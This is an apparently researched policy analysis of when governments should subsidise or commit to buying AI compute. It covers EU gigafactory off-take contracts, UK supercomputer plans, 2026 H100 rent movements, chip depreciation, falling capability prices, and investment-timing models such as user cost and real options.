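# Public subsidies and guaranteed purchases of AI compute: when governments should commit and when they should wait

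## What governments buy when they support AI compute

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Companies and governments either buy it as hardware or rent it by the hour. States have paid for computers since the early days of supercomputing, when American defence agencies supported machines such as the CDC 6600 and national laboratories ran them. Governments are now spending on AI by building new supercomputers and giving researchers and small firms free or cheap computing time. The European Union is also offering to sign contracts for time in data centres not yet built.

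AI chips lose value quickly, so a government that promises today to buy computing time in 2030 may pay well above the market rate. But if it waits, it may have no capacity in 2030 when its researchers or public services need it.

Most AI compute comes from accelerators, which are chips specialised for the calculations AI models need. The best-known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit AI because they perform many calculations at once. Accelerators differ a lot in speed, so buyers often measure capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The EU's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, uses this unit for its planned "AI gigafactories". Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) counts JUPITER, the strongest machine in Europe's existing network of AI centres, as roughly 24,000 H100-equivalents and requires at least 75,000 for a full-scale gigafactory.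 Frontier AI compute means compute of the scale and generation that the most capable current models require. Plenty of useful public compute falls below that level, such as what a university group needs to adapt a small model.

Training produces a model. Thousands of accelerators may work on one job and exchange results continually, so they have to sit close together on a fast network. Inference uses the finished model, for instance to answer a question or summarise a document. An operator can spread inference over many sites and use older or simpler chips. A government that buys a machine for training and then finds that its users mostly want inference has paid for expensive networking it doesn't need. Industry experts put current demand at about 30 percent training and 70 percent inference, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. This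 split is a rough guide at best, because the experts are anonymous and Fakti.bg was relaying another outlet's interviews.

### Three layers of cost

The first layer is the computing equipment: accelerators, ordinary processors, storage and the network that joins them. Spending on this layer is called IT capex. The second layer is the building, with its power supply and cooling. EuroHPC JU asks for at least 120 megawatts of electrical capacity at a medium-sized gigafactory and 150 at a large one, or about 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The third layer is operation, which covers electricity, staff, maintenance, software and user support.

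An announcement that refers to only one of these layers is easy to misread. The EU may contribute at most 17 percent of a gigafactory's IT capex. If the participating states match that exactly, public money covers 34 percent of IT capex, which the European Commission has presented as a share of the project's costs, according to Fakti.bg. But IT capex excludes buildings, staff and electricity. If equipment made up 60 percent of a site's lifetime cost (an invented figure, for illustration), the public share of the total would be about 20 percent.

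### Owning, renting, or paying for someone else's use

A government that owns a supercomputer pays for all three layers and decides who uses the machine. It also bears the loss in value when better chips come out, and it must fund a replacement. The British science and technology ministry (DSIT) warned in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) of a "cliff-edge" because most of the country's public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months.

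When a government rents compute, a cloud provider owns the machines and the government pays for hours of use, which it can increase or cut more easily than it could resize its own data center. The price includes the provider's margin, and the government owns none of the hardware when the contract ends. Rented compute can be access to a bare machine, a managed platform that adds the software developers use to build and adjust models, or a finished service that supplies a working model a public office can use without AI engineers. EuroHPC JU wants managed platforms and finished services, and has ruled out buying bare machine hours alone.

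Under the third arrangement, the government gives researchers or companies a voucher or discount to buy compute from commercial providers. Davies and Vipra (2025) cite India's compute vouchers as an example in *Computing Commons*, a survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They think the approach works well for small AI firms but risks subsidising the companies that already dominate the market. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) say that relying on private suppliers in general is fast because the government doesn't spend years building, but that officials may learn so little about the technology that they become worse at negotiating the next contract.

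The usual argument for owning compute is control. In 2026 British firms lost access to a frontier model after a decision in another country, and University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* concludes that anyone who rents AI from abroad can have it switched off by someone else. Bristol hosts one of Britain's public supercomputers, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The incident is also weaker evidence for owning hardware than it seems, because the firms lost a model, which a national supercomputer does not by itself replace. Ownership also does not remove the dependence on foreign chips. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with three American chip companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to secure access to hardware for the gigafactories, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU information site.

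In practice governments mix the three. Britain's AI Research Resource consists of public supercomputers at Bristol and Cambridge, and DSIT (2026) describes access as free for researchers, start-ups and small firms. DSIT planned from the start of the expansion to add rented cloud capacity, mainly for inference and sudden peaks in demand. A call for cloud access appeared on the government's *AI Research Resource* (2026) page in July 2026.

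### The forms of support

A grant contributes to the cost of a project, and the recipient does not have to repay it. Tax relief reduces the tax bill of a company that invests, for instance by letting it deduct the price of equipment sooner. Any company that meets the conditions can claim it. With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower defaults, so it may end up paying nothing or as much as the full amount of the loan.

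These three forms of support help whoever builds the facility, while subsidised user access gives people who need computing time vouchers, discounts or free hours on a public machine.

The remaining two are promises to buy. An off-take agreement is a contract to buy a set amount of a facility's output over several years. A buyer who signs one early and on a large scale is an anchor customer, and the developer can show the contract to banks and investors as evidence of future income. An advance market commitment is a government's binding promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, if someone develops it and it meets a stated standard.

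EU law let the Union and its partner states support gigafactories either by contributing directly to the investment or by guaranteeing demand, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). They chose to guarantee demand. Payments under this model begin only when a site is ready to operate, whereas a direct contribution would have committed public money before then.

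### Programmes in late 2026

The EU wants up to seven gigafactories, four medium-sized and three large, and 18 member states have joined the purchase. EuroHPC JU opened the tender on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November, which it has since postponed more than once. The deadline for medium-sized sites is now 4 February 2027 because some states needed longer to complete their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for large sites is 30 December 2026, and the Commission still plans to choose winners in early 2027, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos have left a consortium that the builder Hochtief was assembling to bid, according to a Handelsblatt report summarised in Presse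 Augsburg's *Bericht*.

Some British figures include others, so adding them together would double-count money. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* announces £1.1 billion for an AI Hardware Plan, including £750 million for a national AI supercomputer. Of that £750 million, £400 million is for chips, including a £150 million advance market commitment. The supercomputer will join the AI Research Resource, which has its own expansion budget that may overlap with the £750 million. A separate machine in Edinburgh, for general science as well as AI, also has a budget of up to £750 million.

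| Programme | Instrument | Public sum | Duration | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Gigafactories, medium (up to 4) | Off-take agreement | €100m of firm EU money per site, up to €400m more later; states at least match | Five years of payments from the start of operation | Bids due 4 February 2027 | EuroHPC JU |
| EU AI Gigafactories, large (up to 3) | Off-take agreement | €200m of firm EU money per site, up to €800m more later; states at least match | Five years of payments from the start of operation | Bids due 30 December 2026 | El Derecho |
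| UK AI Research Resource | Public supercomputers and rented cloud, free to users | Over £1bn | To 2030 | Running; cloud call added July 2026 | DSIT |
| UK national supercomputer, Edinburgh | Public ownership | Up to £750m | Planned start in 2027 | In preparation when announced in 2025 | DSIT |
| UK national AI supercomputer | Public ownership | £750m, including £400m for chips | Planned start in 2030 | Announced in 2026 | University of Bristol |
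| UK chip commitment | Advance market commitment | £150m, inside the £400m | Award planned for summer 2026 | Announced in 2026 | UK government |

Political control of the items in the last two rows has changed. The official page for DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* now labels it as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government.

Outside Europe, the instruments vary more. The main American federal scheme for researchers, the National AI Research Resource, was still a pilot when Sitaraman and Parek described it in May 2025, and it ran mostly on donations. Cloud companies such as Amazon gave computing time, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave access to models and tools. Donations keep the government's initial costs low but leave the size of the programme up to the donors. India was combining subsidies for computing time with money for start-ups. Canada was working through a network of research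 institutes that draw on public and private resources. New York State was paying for a computing centre in Buffalo and leaving most of the technical decisions to partner universities.

### Public sums beside private ones

The headline figure for the gigafactory programme is €30 billion, of which about €20 billion is private investment that the Commission hopes to attract. Public money accounts for up to €10 billion, half from the EU and half from member states. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), only about €1 billion of the EU's half is firm, and member states are to match it. The rest of the EU's half depends on an EU budget that has not yet been agreed.

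Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count reported by Tom's Hardware after their first-quarter results. A year earlier, DSIT had put the largest cloud companies' commitments for 2025 at over $300 billion. The 2026 plan comes to roughly $2 billion a day. The firm public money for all seven gigafactories, matched by the states and paid out over five years, would cover about one day of that spending. In Britain, DSIT counted £44 billion of private investment in AI data centres over twelve months, compared with up to £2 billion of public money for compute between 2025 and 2030.

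The two figures are not directly comparable, because the companies' figure is worldwide and includes buildings and equipment for their ordinary business. A research ministry also has no reason to match that spending. Still, the gap suggests that public buyers of this size have very little influence on accelerator prices and mostly pay the price set by the large companies' demand. A government has much more influence over a single site. EuroHPC JU estimates that a large gigafactory costs €4–5 billion or more. If it spends enough on equipment, it could receive up to €1 billion from the EU and at least as much from the states. Funding on that scale can affect whether a site goes ahead, in which country, and who gets time on it.

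### What a government decides

A government that supports compute has to choose a date, a quantity, a price rule and a way out.

The timing of a commitment includes both when the government signs and how long its promise lasts. A gigafactory consortium that signs in mid-2027 may take up to 18 months to prepare and then receives payments for five years, so the contract could run until the end of 2033. The quantity may be set as a number of chips, hours of compute or a budget.

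A contract's price rule determines how much compute the government gets when market rates change. Suppose a government sets aside €20 million a year for accelerator time and the going rate is €2 an hour. A contract fixed at that price buys 10 million hours every year. A contract that follows the market would buy 20 million hours in the third year if the rate had fallen to €1, but only 5 million if it had risen to €4. The government's way out of the contract might be an end date, a right to cancel for a fee, or a second phase it can decline.

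A government can decide separately whether to commit or wait on each of the four. In its gigafactory tender, the EU commits to a first round of purchases and postpones a second round, worth up to four times as much, until it knows its budget for 2028 to 2034. Britain fixed the sum it would spend on new chips before it knew whose chips it would buy.

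## Which compute costs fall, how fast, and which do not

Since 2023, the hourly rate for Nvidia's H100 accelerator has fallen to about a fifth of its old level within three years and has also risen by half within seven months. Over roughly the same period, the price of a correct answer on a given science test fell by a factor of several hundred, while the best model available at any time became more expensive to run. People call all of these "the cost of compute", so they can easily use a forecast of one price to budget for another.

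Five prices matter for public support:

- how many calculations a dollar of new hardware buys
- the hourly rent of a given chip
- the price of a fixed level of AI capability, such as a certain score on a science test
- the cost of running the best current model on a hard task
- the cost of power and buildings

Which of them a government pays depends on whether it owns compute, rents it or buys a finished AI service.

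### Calculations per dollar

Rahman, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in 2024, found that AI hardware performance per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year. At that pace, a fixed budget buys 2.2 times as many calculations after three years and 3.7 times as many after five. The price of computing fell faster from 1940 to 2001, by a factor of 1.51 a year, according to Epoch AI figures in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

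In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) treat Rahman's figure as a 30 percent yearly fall in cost. But if a dollar buys 30 percent more computation each year, the cost of each calculation falls by only 23 percent a year. After five years, a calculation would cost 27 percent of today's price rather than 17 percent.

Counting calculations also misses part of what makes a new chip better, because running a model depends on how fast the chip can read its memory and exchange data with other chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for "agentic" inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures measure total capacity, not prices, but they suggest that an old chip may fall behind faster at inference than the 30 percent trend implies.

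### The rent of an H100

There is no single market rate for an H100. In July 2026, renting one cost from $1.38 an hour on small clouds to $12.29 on the largest, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). Firms that track the market take an average of many quotes, and their results depend on which providers and contract lengths they include.

H100s were scarce when cloud companies began to offer them in 2023. Hourly rates once reached around $8, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. LeoDex is a minor news site, and the figure is rough. By October 2025, one-year contracts were available at $1.70 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Part of that drop reflects the length of the contract, because a yearly contract normally costs less per hour than a short rental.

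Then the price began to rise, and by March 2026 the one-year contract cost $2.35. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU because customers were holding on to what they had. Silicon Data, another tracker, put the H100 at just under $2 in January and close to $3 in early August, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. The cloud company Nebius raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50, effective 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Its prices for newer Nvidia chips rose by 19 to 21 percent.

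The size of the 2026 rise in rents is less certain than its direction. Two news reports rely on the same blog post by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, based on data from the tracker Ornn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives a rise of 35 percent for the H100 between January and October, while the Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54 percent. The 35 percent figure is safer because the Russian article may have mixed up two sets of numbers. It gives rises since January of 9 to 143 percent across chips, but Asianet Newsable reports that same range for how far rents stood above a normal depreciation path.

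Ornn's data also show that H100 rents dipped about 23 percent below their January level during the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis was reporting a sold-out market. An official who followed only Ornn in March would have concluded that compute was still getting cheaper. But a one-year contract signed that month, on a cash budget fixed in October 2025, would have bought 28 percent fewer hours than planned.

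China had the same shortage. In September 2026, a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month for H100 servers on a three-month lease, above the usual 82,500, and still found none, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. Published prices understate such a shortage because they record only completed deals.

### Power, buildings and memory

Electricity has never fallen in price nearly as fast as computing. The price of American household electricity fell about 5% a year between 1892 and 1973, while the industry was developing, according to Epoch AI figures reported by Pplware. Buildings, transformers and cooling plants have no equivalent of a new chip generation that does the same job for a quarter less.

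Electricity is a small part of the cost of an hour of compute. At the gigafactory tender's figure of about 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and an assumed price of €0.10 per kilowatt-hour, it costs €0.15 an hour, compared with a rent of two or three dollars. Doubling the electricity price would barely change the rent. The total bill is still serious for the operator of a whole site, since drawing 150 megawatts continuously would cost about €130 million a year at the same assumed price.

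Power affects the price of compute mainly when a site cannot get enough electricity. A finished accelerator earns nothing until it has a power connection, so owners of chips that are already running can charge more. In China, grid construction cannot keep pace with the growth in computing and has become a key constraint, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*.

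Memory chips can cause the same kind of shortage. Every accelerator needs fast memory, so if memory makers fall short, fewer accelerators reach the market, no matter how many processors chip factories make. Users who cannot get new accelerators keep their old ones, and rents rise for both. Ordinary servers also need memory. When Nebius raised prices on its general-purpose machines, the price of memory rose by 41 percent and that of processors by 25 percent, according to Asianet Newsable. These increases are consistent with a global memory shortage, though one company's prices are weak evidence of it.

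When chips are scarce, old accelerators keep their value because operators can't replace them. But if power is scarce and new chips are available, operators have a reason to remove old accelerators early, since newer ones would do more computing with the same electricity.

Nobody knows how long the present shortage will last. Supply is growing fast. Broadcom shipped chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before, according to Epoch AI. At about 1.5 kilowatts each, that is enough to fill 20 European gigafactories of 150 megawatts. Rents rose anyway because demand grew faster. If demand growth slows, deliveries on this scale could push rents down quickly, and a government that had assumed the 2026 rise would last would be stuck with expensive contracts.

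### How long an accelerator stays useful

An accelerator can keep working long after it stops earning more than it costs to power and maintain. Accountants have to guess in advance how many years it will be worth running. Under straight-line depreciation, the usual method, a company spreads the purchase price evenly over those years. For an accelerator bought for €30,000 (an invented price), depreciation is €5,000 a year if the expected life is six years and €10,000 a year if it is three.

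Andreessen Horowitz assumed in its comparison that chips last six years. Critics of the cloud companies think about three years is right, according to the Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). World Journal reports that in late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, accused the large cloud companies of stretching the assumed lives of their chips to understate depreciation, and called it fraud. Companies do have an incentive to assume a longer life, since it raises this year's profit.

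Rents in 2026 are evidence against the critics. Every chip in Andreessen Horowitz's comparison rented for more than a six-year depreciation schedule would imply, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January, according to Asianet Newsable. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so it has a reason to publicise this finding, but Silicon Data's figures also support it.

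Long leases are better evidence because their prices reflect expectations about rents in the years ahead. In October 2026 a Chinese provider offered H100 servers on a five-year lease at 84,000 yuan a month, only 3.4 percent below a one-year lease elsewhere in the country, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. If both sides expected rents to fall by 20 percent a year, a fair five-year price would be about a third lower than the one-year price. The provider evidently thinks it can get more than that. But no customer had signed when the offer became public, so the price shows only what the seller hopes to get.

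In September, a seller in China asked 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server on the resale market, when the highest rent was 85,000 yuan a month, according to Shanghai Metals Market. Even at that rent, a buyer would need 40 months to recover the purchase price, not counting power and repairs. A buyer at that price is relying on the H100, launched in 2022, still being in demand in 2030.

This evidence may not settle the dispute, because rents reflect how scarce chips are now, and the H100 lost most of its rental value before regaining some. A six-year life looked too generous in October 2025 but looks cautious a year later. A prudent public owner would budget for replacement after about four years and treat any further use as a bonus, particularly if the machine has to serve users who want recent hardware. Older machines can still be useful for lighter work. Nvidia's almost ten-year-old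 V100 still runs some medium-sized language models, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*.

### The price of a fixed level of capability

Someone who only wants a task done cares little about chips. Here prices have fallen much faster, but researchers disagree widely about how fast.

Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of AI models had fallen by 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, as Pplware reports. They used five tests of mathematics, science and game skills, and identified the cheapest model that reached each score at each date. To calculate the cost, they counted all the tokens (chunks of text of up to about a word) that the model used, as well as the price providers charged per token. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about $0.30 per question to reach a certain score on GPQA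 Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, according to Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new level, at 66 percent a quarter, and the rate slows to 32 percent a quarter two years later. These rates are equivalent to drops of about 75-fold and fivefold a year. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

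Gundlach and colleagues also calculated the cost of whole test runs from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that it fell five- to tenfold a year. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, then estimated how cost changed over time at a given score. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year, with a plausible range of 2.4 to 11.5. For software engineering, they had only 13 data points, which are consistent with no fall. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attributed the remaining gain of about threefold a year to better algorithms. Better algorithms also benefit owners of old chips, since the same H100 can answer more questions each year.

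Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured how prices moved across all models on sale, as a statistical office would. He matched the posted prices of 3,208 models to a capability scale built from test scores. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10 to 59 percent. Prices fell only in 2025 and were flat in the first seven months of 2026. Individual models hardly got cheaper, but buyers gained because new models offered more capability at similar prices.

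Zhu's first version, in August 2026, also included a result on the price per completed task. He withdrew that result in November because he had token counts from only one point in time, so his data could not show whether the price per task had risen or fallen. This neither refutes nor confirms Epoch AI's estimate, since Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices.

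Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, sorted models into price tiers and found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Put into the same terms, the estimates look like this:

| Study | What stays fixed | Period | Cost after one year of what costs $100 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman, via Pplware | Test score, using the cheapest model | Since 2023 | About $8 |
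| Gundlach and colleagues | Test score, using models with the best value | April 2024 to November 2025 | $10 to $20 |
| Du | Price tier, per token | 2020 to 2026 | $53 (economy), $64 (mid-tier) |
| Zhu | Capability, across all models, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | $60 |
| Zhu | The same model from the same seller, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | $93 |

The estimates differ mostly because they assume different buyer behavior. Emberson and Roodman assume a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. The bottom row applies to a ministry that certifies one model and keeps it for three years. Test scores also exaggerate the fall in cost if developers train their models for the tests, a problem that all of these researchers except perhaps Du had to deal with. A public buyer should expect savings well below thirteenfold, and how far below depends largely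 on whether its contract lets it change models.

### The cost of working at the frontier

The best available model has become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a test run with the record-holding model rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, depending on the test. The range is wide because few models hold a record, with seven on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two tests. The cost of a run can rise even as the price per token falls, because a new record may take many more tokens. If each token costs a tenth as much but the record takes a hundred times as many, the run costs ten times as much.

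The best AI models now cost far more to run than merely good ones. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compares models on identical data-analysis tasks at October 2026 list prices. A run with GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 on average, while one with the openly available GLM cost at most $0.055. Splitting the work among several cooperating agents multiplied costs by a further 1.7 to 4 times.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs per task have risen because models now finish much longer tasks. On the longest tasks they complete half the time, the best models still cost about 3 percent of what a person would, and this share has not risen. Epoch AI adds that capabilities that are expensive at the frontier soon become cheap. Both points are reassuring for a company that replaces paid labour. They are less reassuring for a university group, because its grant of computing time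 doesn't grow when tasks get longer and it often needs the newest capability before it becomes cheap.

The cost of training a frontier model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. If that continues, a budget that pays for one frontier training run today will pay for about a twelfth of one in two years. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI.

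### Which price matters to which buyer

A tax office that wants to summarise letters has a fixed task, so its costs will probably keep falling, even if GPU rents rise, as long as it can switch to cheaper models. The danger is that it orders too much computing. If the same letters need a fifth of the computing next year, most of the GPU hours in a fixed contract will go unused unless the office finds other work for them.

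A university group that trains its own mid-sized models needs actual chips, so it should watch hourly rents and the 30 percent hardware trend. Rents can move against that trend for a year or more, as they did in 2026. The operator of a public supercomputer must watch the purchase price, the machine's useful life and the power supply. Of these, only the purchase price, measured per calculation, has a dependable downward trend.

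A government that wants its researchers or companies to work at the frontier faces rising costs whenever it starts. If it waits two years, it will get today's frontier for much less money, but the frontier will have moved by then. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the capacity is for, and largely determines when to buy.

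## How to work out when to buy

A buyer who waits gets a faster machine for the same money but starts work later. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a 1999 paper by University of Arizona astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, calculates when the faster machine makes up for the lost time. It assumes that a fixed budget buys twice as much computing power every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law. The astronomers wrote it partly as a joke, but the mathematics is sound.

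### When a delayed computation finishes first

Suppose a calculation would take N months on the best machine the budget buys today. If the buyer waits s months, the new machine is 2^(s/18) times as fast and needs only N × 2^(−s/18) months. The result arrives after this many months:

s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Each month of waiting delays the start by a month but also shortens the run. If the run would take N months starting today, it shrinks at first by N × ln 2 / 18 months for every month of waiting, where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Waiting brings the finish date forward only if the run shrinks by more than a month for each month of delay, so N must exceed 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. A two-year calculation will therefore finish soonest if it starts today, while a four-year one will finish sooner if the buyer puts it off.

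For a job of N months, the best delay is 26 × ln(N/26) months. If the job would take 41.2 months, the buyer waits a year, computes for 26 months and finishes 3.25 months sooner than without the wait. This saves only 8 percent of the time, so a buyer just above the threshold loses almost nothing by starting at once.

Slower progress makes waiting less attractive. If hardware improves by 30 percent a year, as AI hardware has recently, the threshold rises from 26 months to 46. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the waiting argument for scientific computing, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will eventually fail.

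*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to AI models. It considers a developer with a fixed budget and deadline who has to decide when to buy chips and start training. Starting later gives more computing power per dollar but less time to use it. Total computation is greatest when the run lasts 1/g years, where g is the yearly rate of improvement. The paper puts g at 0.281 for hardware, which gives about three and a half years. Training methods improve too, and counting both kinds of progress shortens the best run length to 1.2 years. With newer estimates, Epoch AI puts it at about nine months.

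Developers don't seem to plan this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, from a mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, examined 95 training runs and found that the average run used a chip design 2.5 years old. New chips arrive every year or two, so waiting a few months often gains nothing. Chips also keep some value after a run ends, which Sevilla and colleagues left out. This matters a great deal for a public machine, because it serves many users in turn and whether it was worth buying doesn't depend on any single job.

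### What a chip must yield in a year

A government that wants capacity for years can compare buying a chip now with buying the same capacity a year from now. If it buys now, it ties up the price P for an extra year, which costs interest at rate r. The chip also wears, losing a share d of its value. Meanwhile the price of equal new capacity falls by a share g, and the early buyer misses that saving. In return, the government gets a year of use. Buying now is worthwhile if the benefit of that year, after electricity and other running costs, is at least

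(r + d + g) × P

This amount is the user cost, the cost of owning the asset for a year. For a chip priced at €30,000, with interest of 4 percent, wear of 10 percent and a price fall of 30 percent, the user cost is 44 percent of the price, or €13,200. If the chip would yield €10,000 of benefit in its first year, the government should wait, even though several such years would repay the purchase price.

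The price trend has the largest effect on the result. If prices stayed flat, the same chip would need to yield only €4,200. Every ten percentage points of yearly price decline add €3,000 to that threshold. It is €11,100 at the measured decline of about 23 percent a year in the cost of a calculation, and €19,200 at a 50 percent decline. If prices rose by 10 percent a year, the threshold would be €1,200, and if they rose by more than 14 percent, it would be worth buying chips before anyone needed them.

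Governments disagree about the right interest rate for public projects. Spackman (2018) found that most European institutions used rates in the low single figures, while New Zealand and the federal governments of Australia and Canada typically used rates in the high single figures. The choice hardly matters for chips, because raising the rate from 3 to 7 percent adds €1,200 to the yearly threshold, much less than a plausible error in the price forecast.

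Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2003), in *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, used the same formula for personal computers and warned that adding the rates is a poor approximation when they are this large. The simple sum values wear at the old price, but the worn part would cost less to replace a year later. Correcting for this lowers the threshold in the example from €13,200 to €12,300, assuming the benefit arrives at the end of the year.

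Geske and colleagues also matched the new and used prices of more than 3,000 Compaq and Gateway computers. Physical ageing explained almost none of the loss in value. Most of the loss came from cheaper replacements, and the next largest part from obsolescence, such as an old machine being unable to run new software. An accelerator with too little memory for current models could lose value in the same way. An official who takes g from the price of new computing power should therefore include obsolescence in d. But if g comes from the resale prices of old chips, it already includes wear and obsolescence, so adding them to d would count them twice.

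The user cost is also the rent an owner would have to charge to break even. The encyclopedia entry *User Cost* explains that economists usually have to calculate it because most kinds of capital have no active rental market. Accelerators do have one, so a government can check its calculation against market rents. A user cost of €13,200 a year comes to €1.51 an hour when spread over all 8,760 hours. If the chip is busy only 60 percent of the time, each useful hour costs €2.51, before electricity, buildings and staff.

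Transport planners already use a similar timing test. ATAP's *Discount benefits and costs, calculate summary results*, part of Australia's official guidance on appraising transport projects, recommends starting a project in the first year in which its benefits, as a share of its cost, exceed the discount rate. At 7 percent, a €30,000 chip would pass once it yielded about €2,100 a year, far less than its user cost of €14,100 at the same interest rate. ATAP says the test holds only under certain assumptions, and a steady construction cost must be one of them. Lapeyre and Quinet (2017), in *A Simple GDP-based Model for Public Investments at Risk*, derived the more general rule that the first-year return must reach the discount rate minus the growth rate of the construction cost. If that cost falls by 30 percent a year, the required return rises by 30 percentage points, as in the user-cost rule.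 Their rule leaves out wear because they assume that the benefits last forever.

### What uncertainty adds

So far we have assumed that the government knows all the rates in advance. When it doesn't, waiting has another advantage, because the government may learn that the purchase would be a mistake. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains this with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

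If the firm builds today, it can expect revenue worth $1,100 and a net gain of $300. If it waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price has risen. The factory would then be worth $1,650, for a gain of $850. A 50% chance of gaining $850, discounted by one year, is worth $386 today. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now, even though the firm gives up a year's sales. This difference is the option value of being able to decide later. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost sales would outweigh the benefit of being able to avoid a mistake.

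In reality, prices keep moving after the first year. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), McDonald and Siegel solved the problem for a project whose value changes continuously and unpredictably. Such work grew into real-options theory, so called because the right to invest resembles a financial option to buy a share at a set price. Lapeyre and Quinet credit a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck with spreading the theory's methods among firms.

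The basic version of the model rests on four assumptions:

- The buyer pays a fixed cost and can never recover it.
- The opportunity to invest never expires.
- The project's value changes by a random percentage in each period, regardless of what happened before.
- Investors can hedge the risk or are indifferent to it.

Three numbers then determine when to invest: the interest rate r, the volatility σ and the payout rate δ. Volatility is the typical size of a year's random change in value. At 20 percent, the value stays within roughly 20 percent of its expected path in about two years out of three. The payout rate is the share of its value that a finished project yields each year, which the buyer gives up by waiting. The buyer should invest once the project's value reaches

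cost × β / (β − 1), where β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²)

In Pindyck's standard case, the interest rate and payout rate are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent. The terms containing r − δ disappear and σ² is 0.04, so β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2. The project must therefore be worth twice its cost to justify investing now.

*A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal, 1997) describes the choice as one between a larger net benefit and an earlier one. Suppose a project costs €1 and is worth €1 today. With β at 2, a buyer who plans to wait until the value has multiplied by x must divide the eventual gain by x² to find what it is worth today, because that moment may be far off or never come. The best target is a value of €2, which brings a gain of €1, worth €0.25 today. A target of €1.50 brings a gain of €0.50, worth €0.22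 today, and a target of €3 brings a gain of €2, also worth €0.22.

The requirement is sensitive to the payout. If the payout rises from 4 to 8 percent, the project needs to be worth only 1.39 times its cost, because waiting gives up more. Greater volatility raises the requirement, but it doesn't always delay investment, because a project whose value swings more can also reach a higher requirement sooner. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment Timing in a Real Options Model* (Wong, 2007) cites a proof by Sarkar (2000) that greater volatility can either delay investment or bring it forward.

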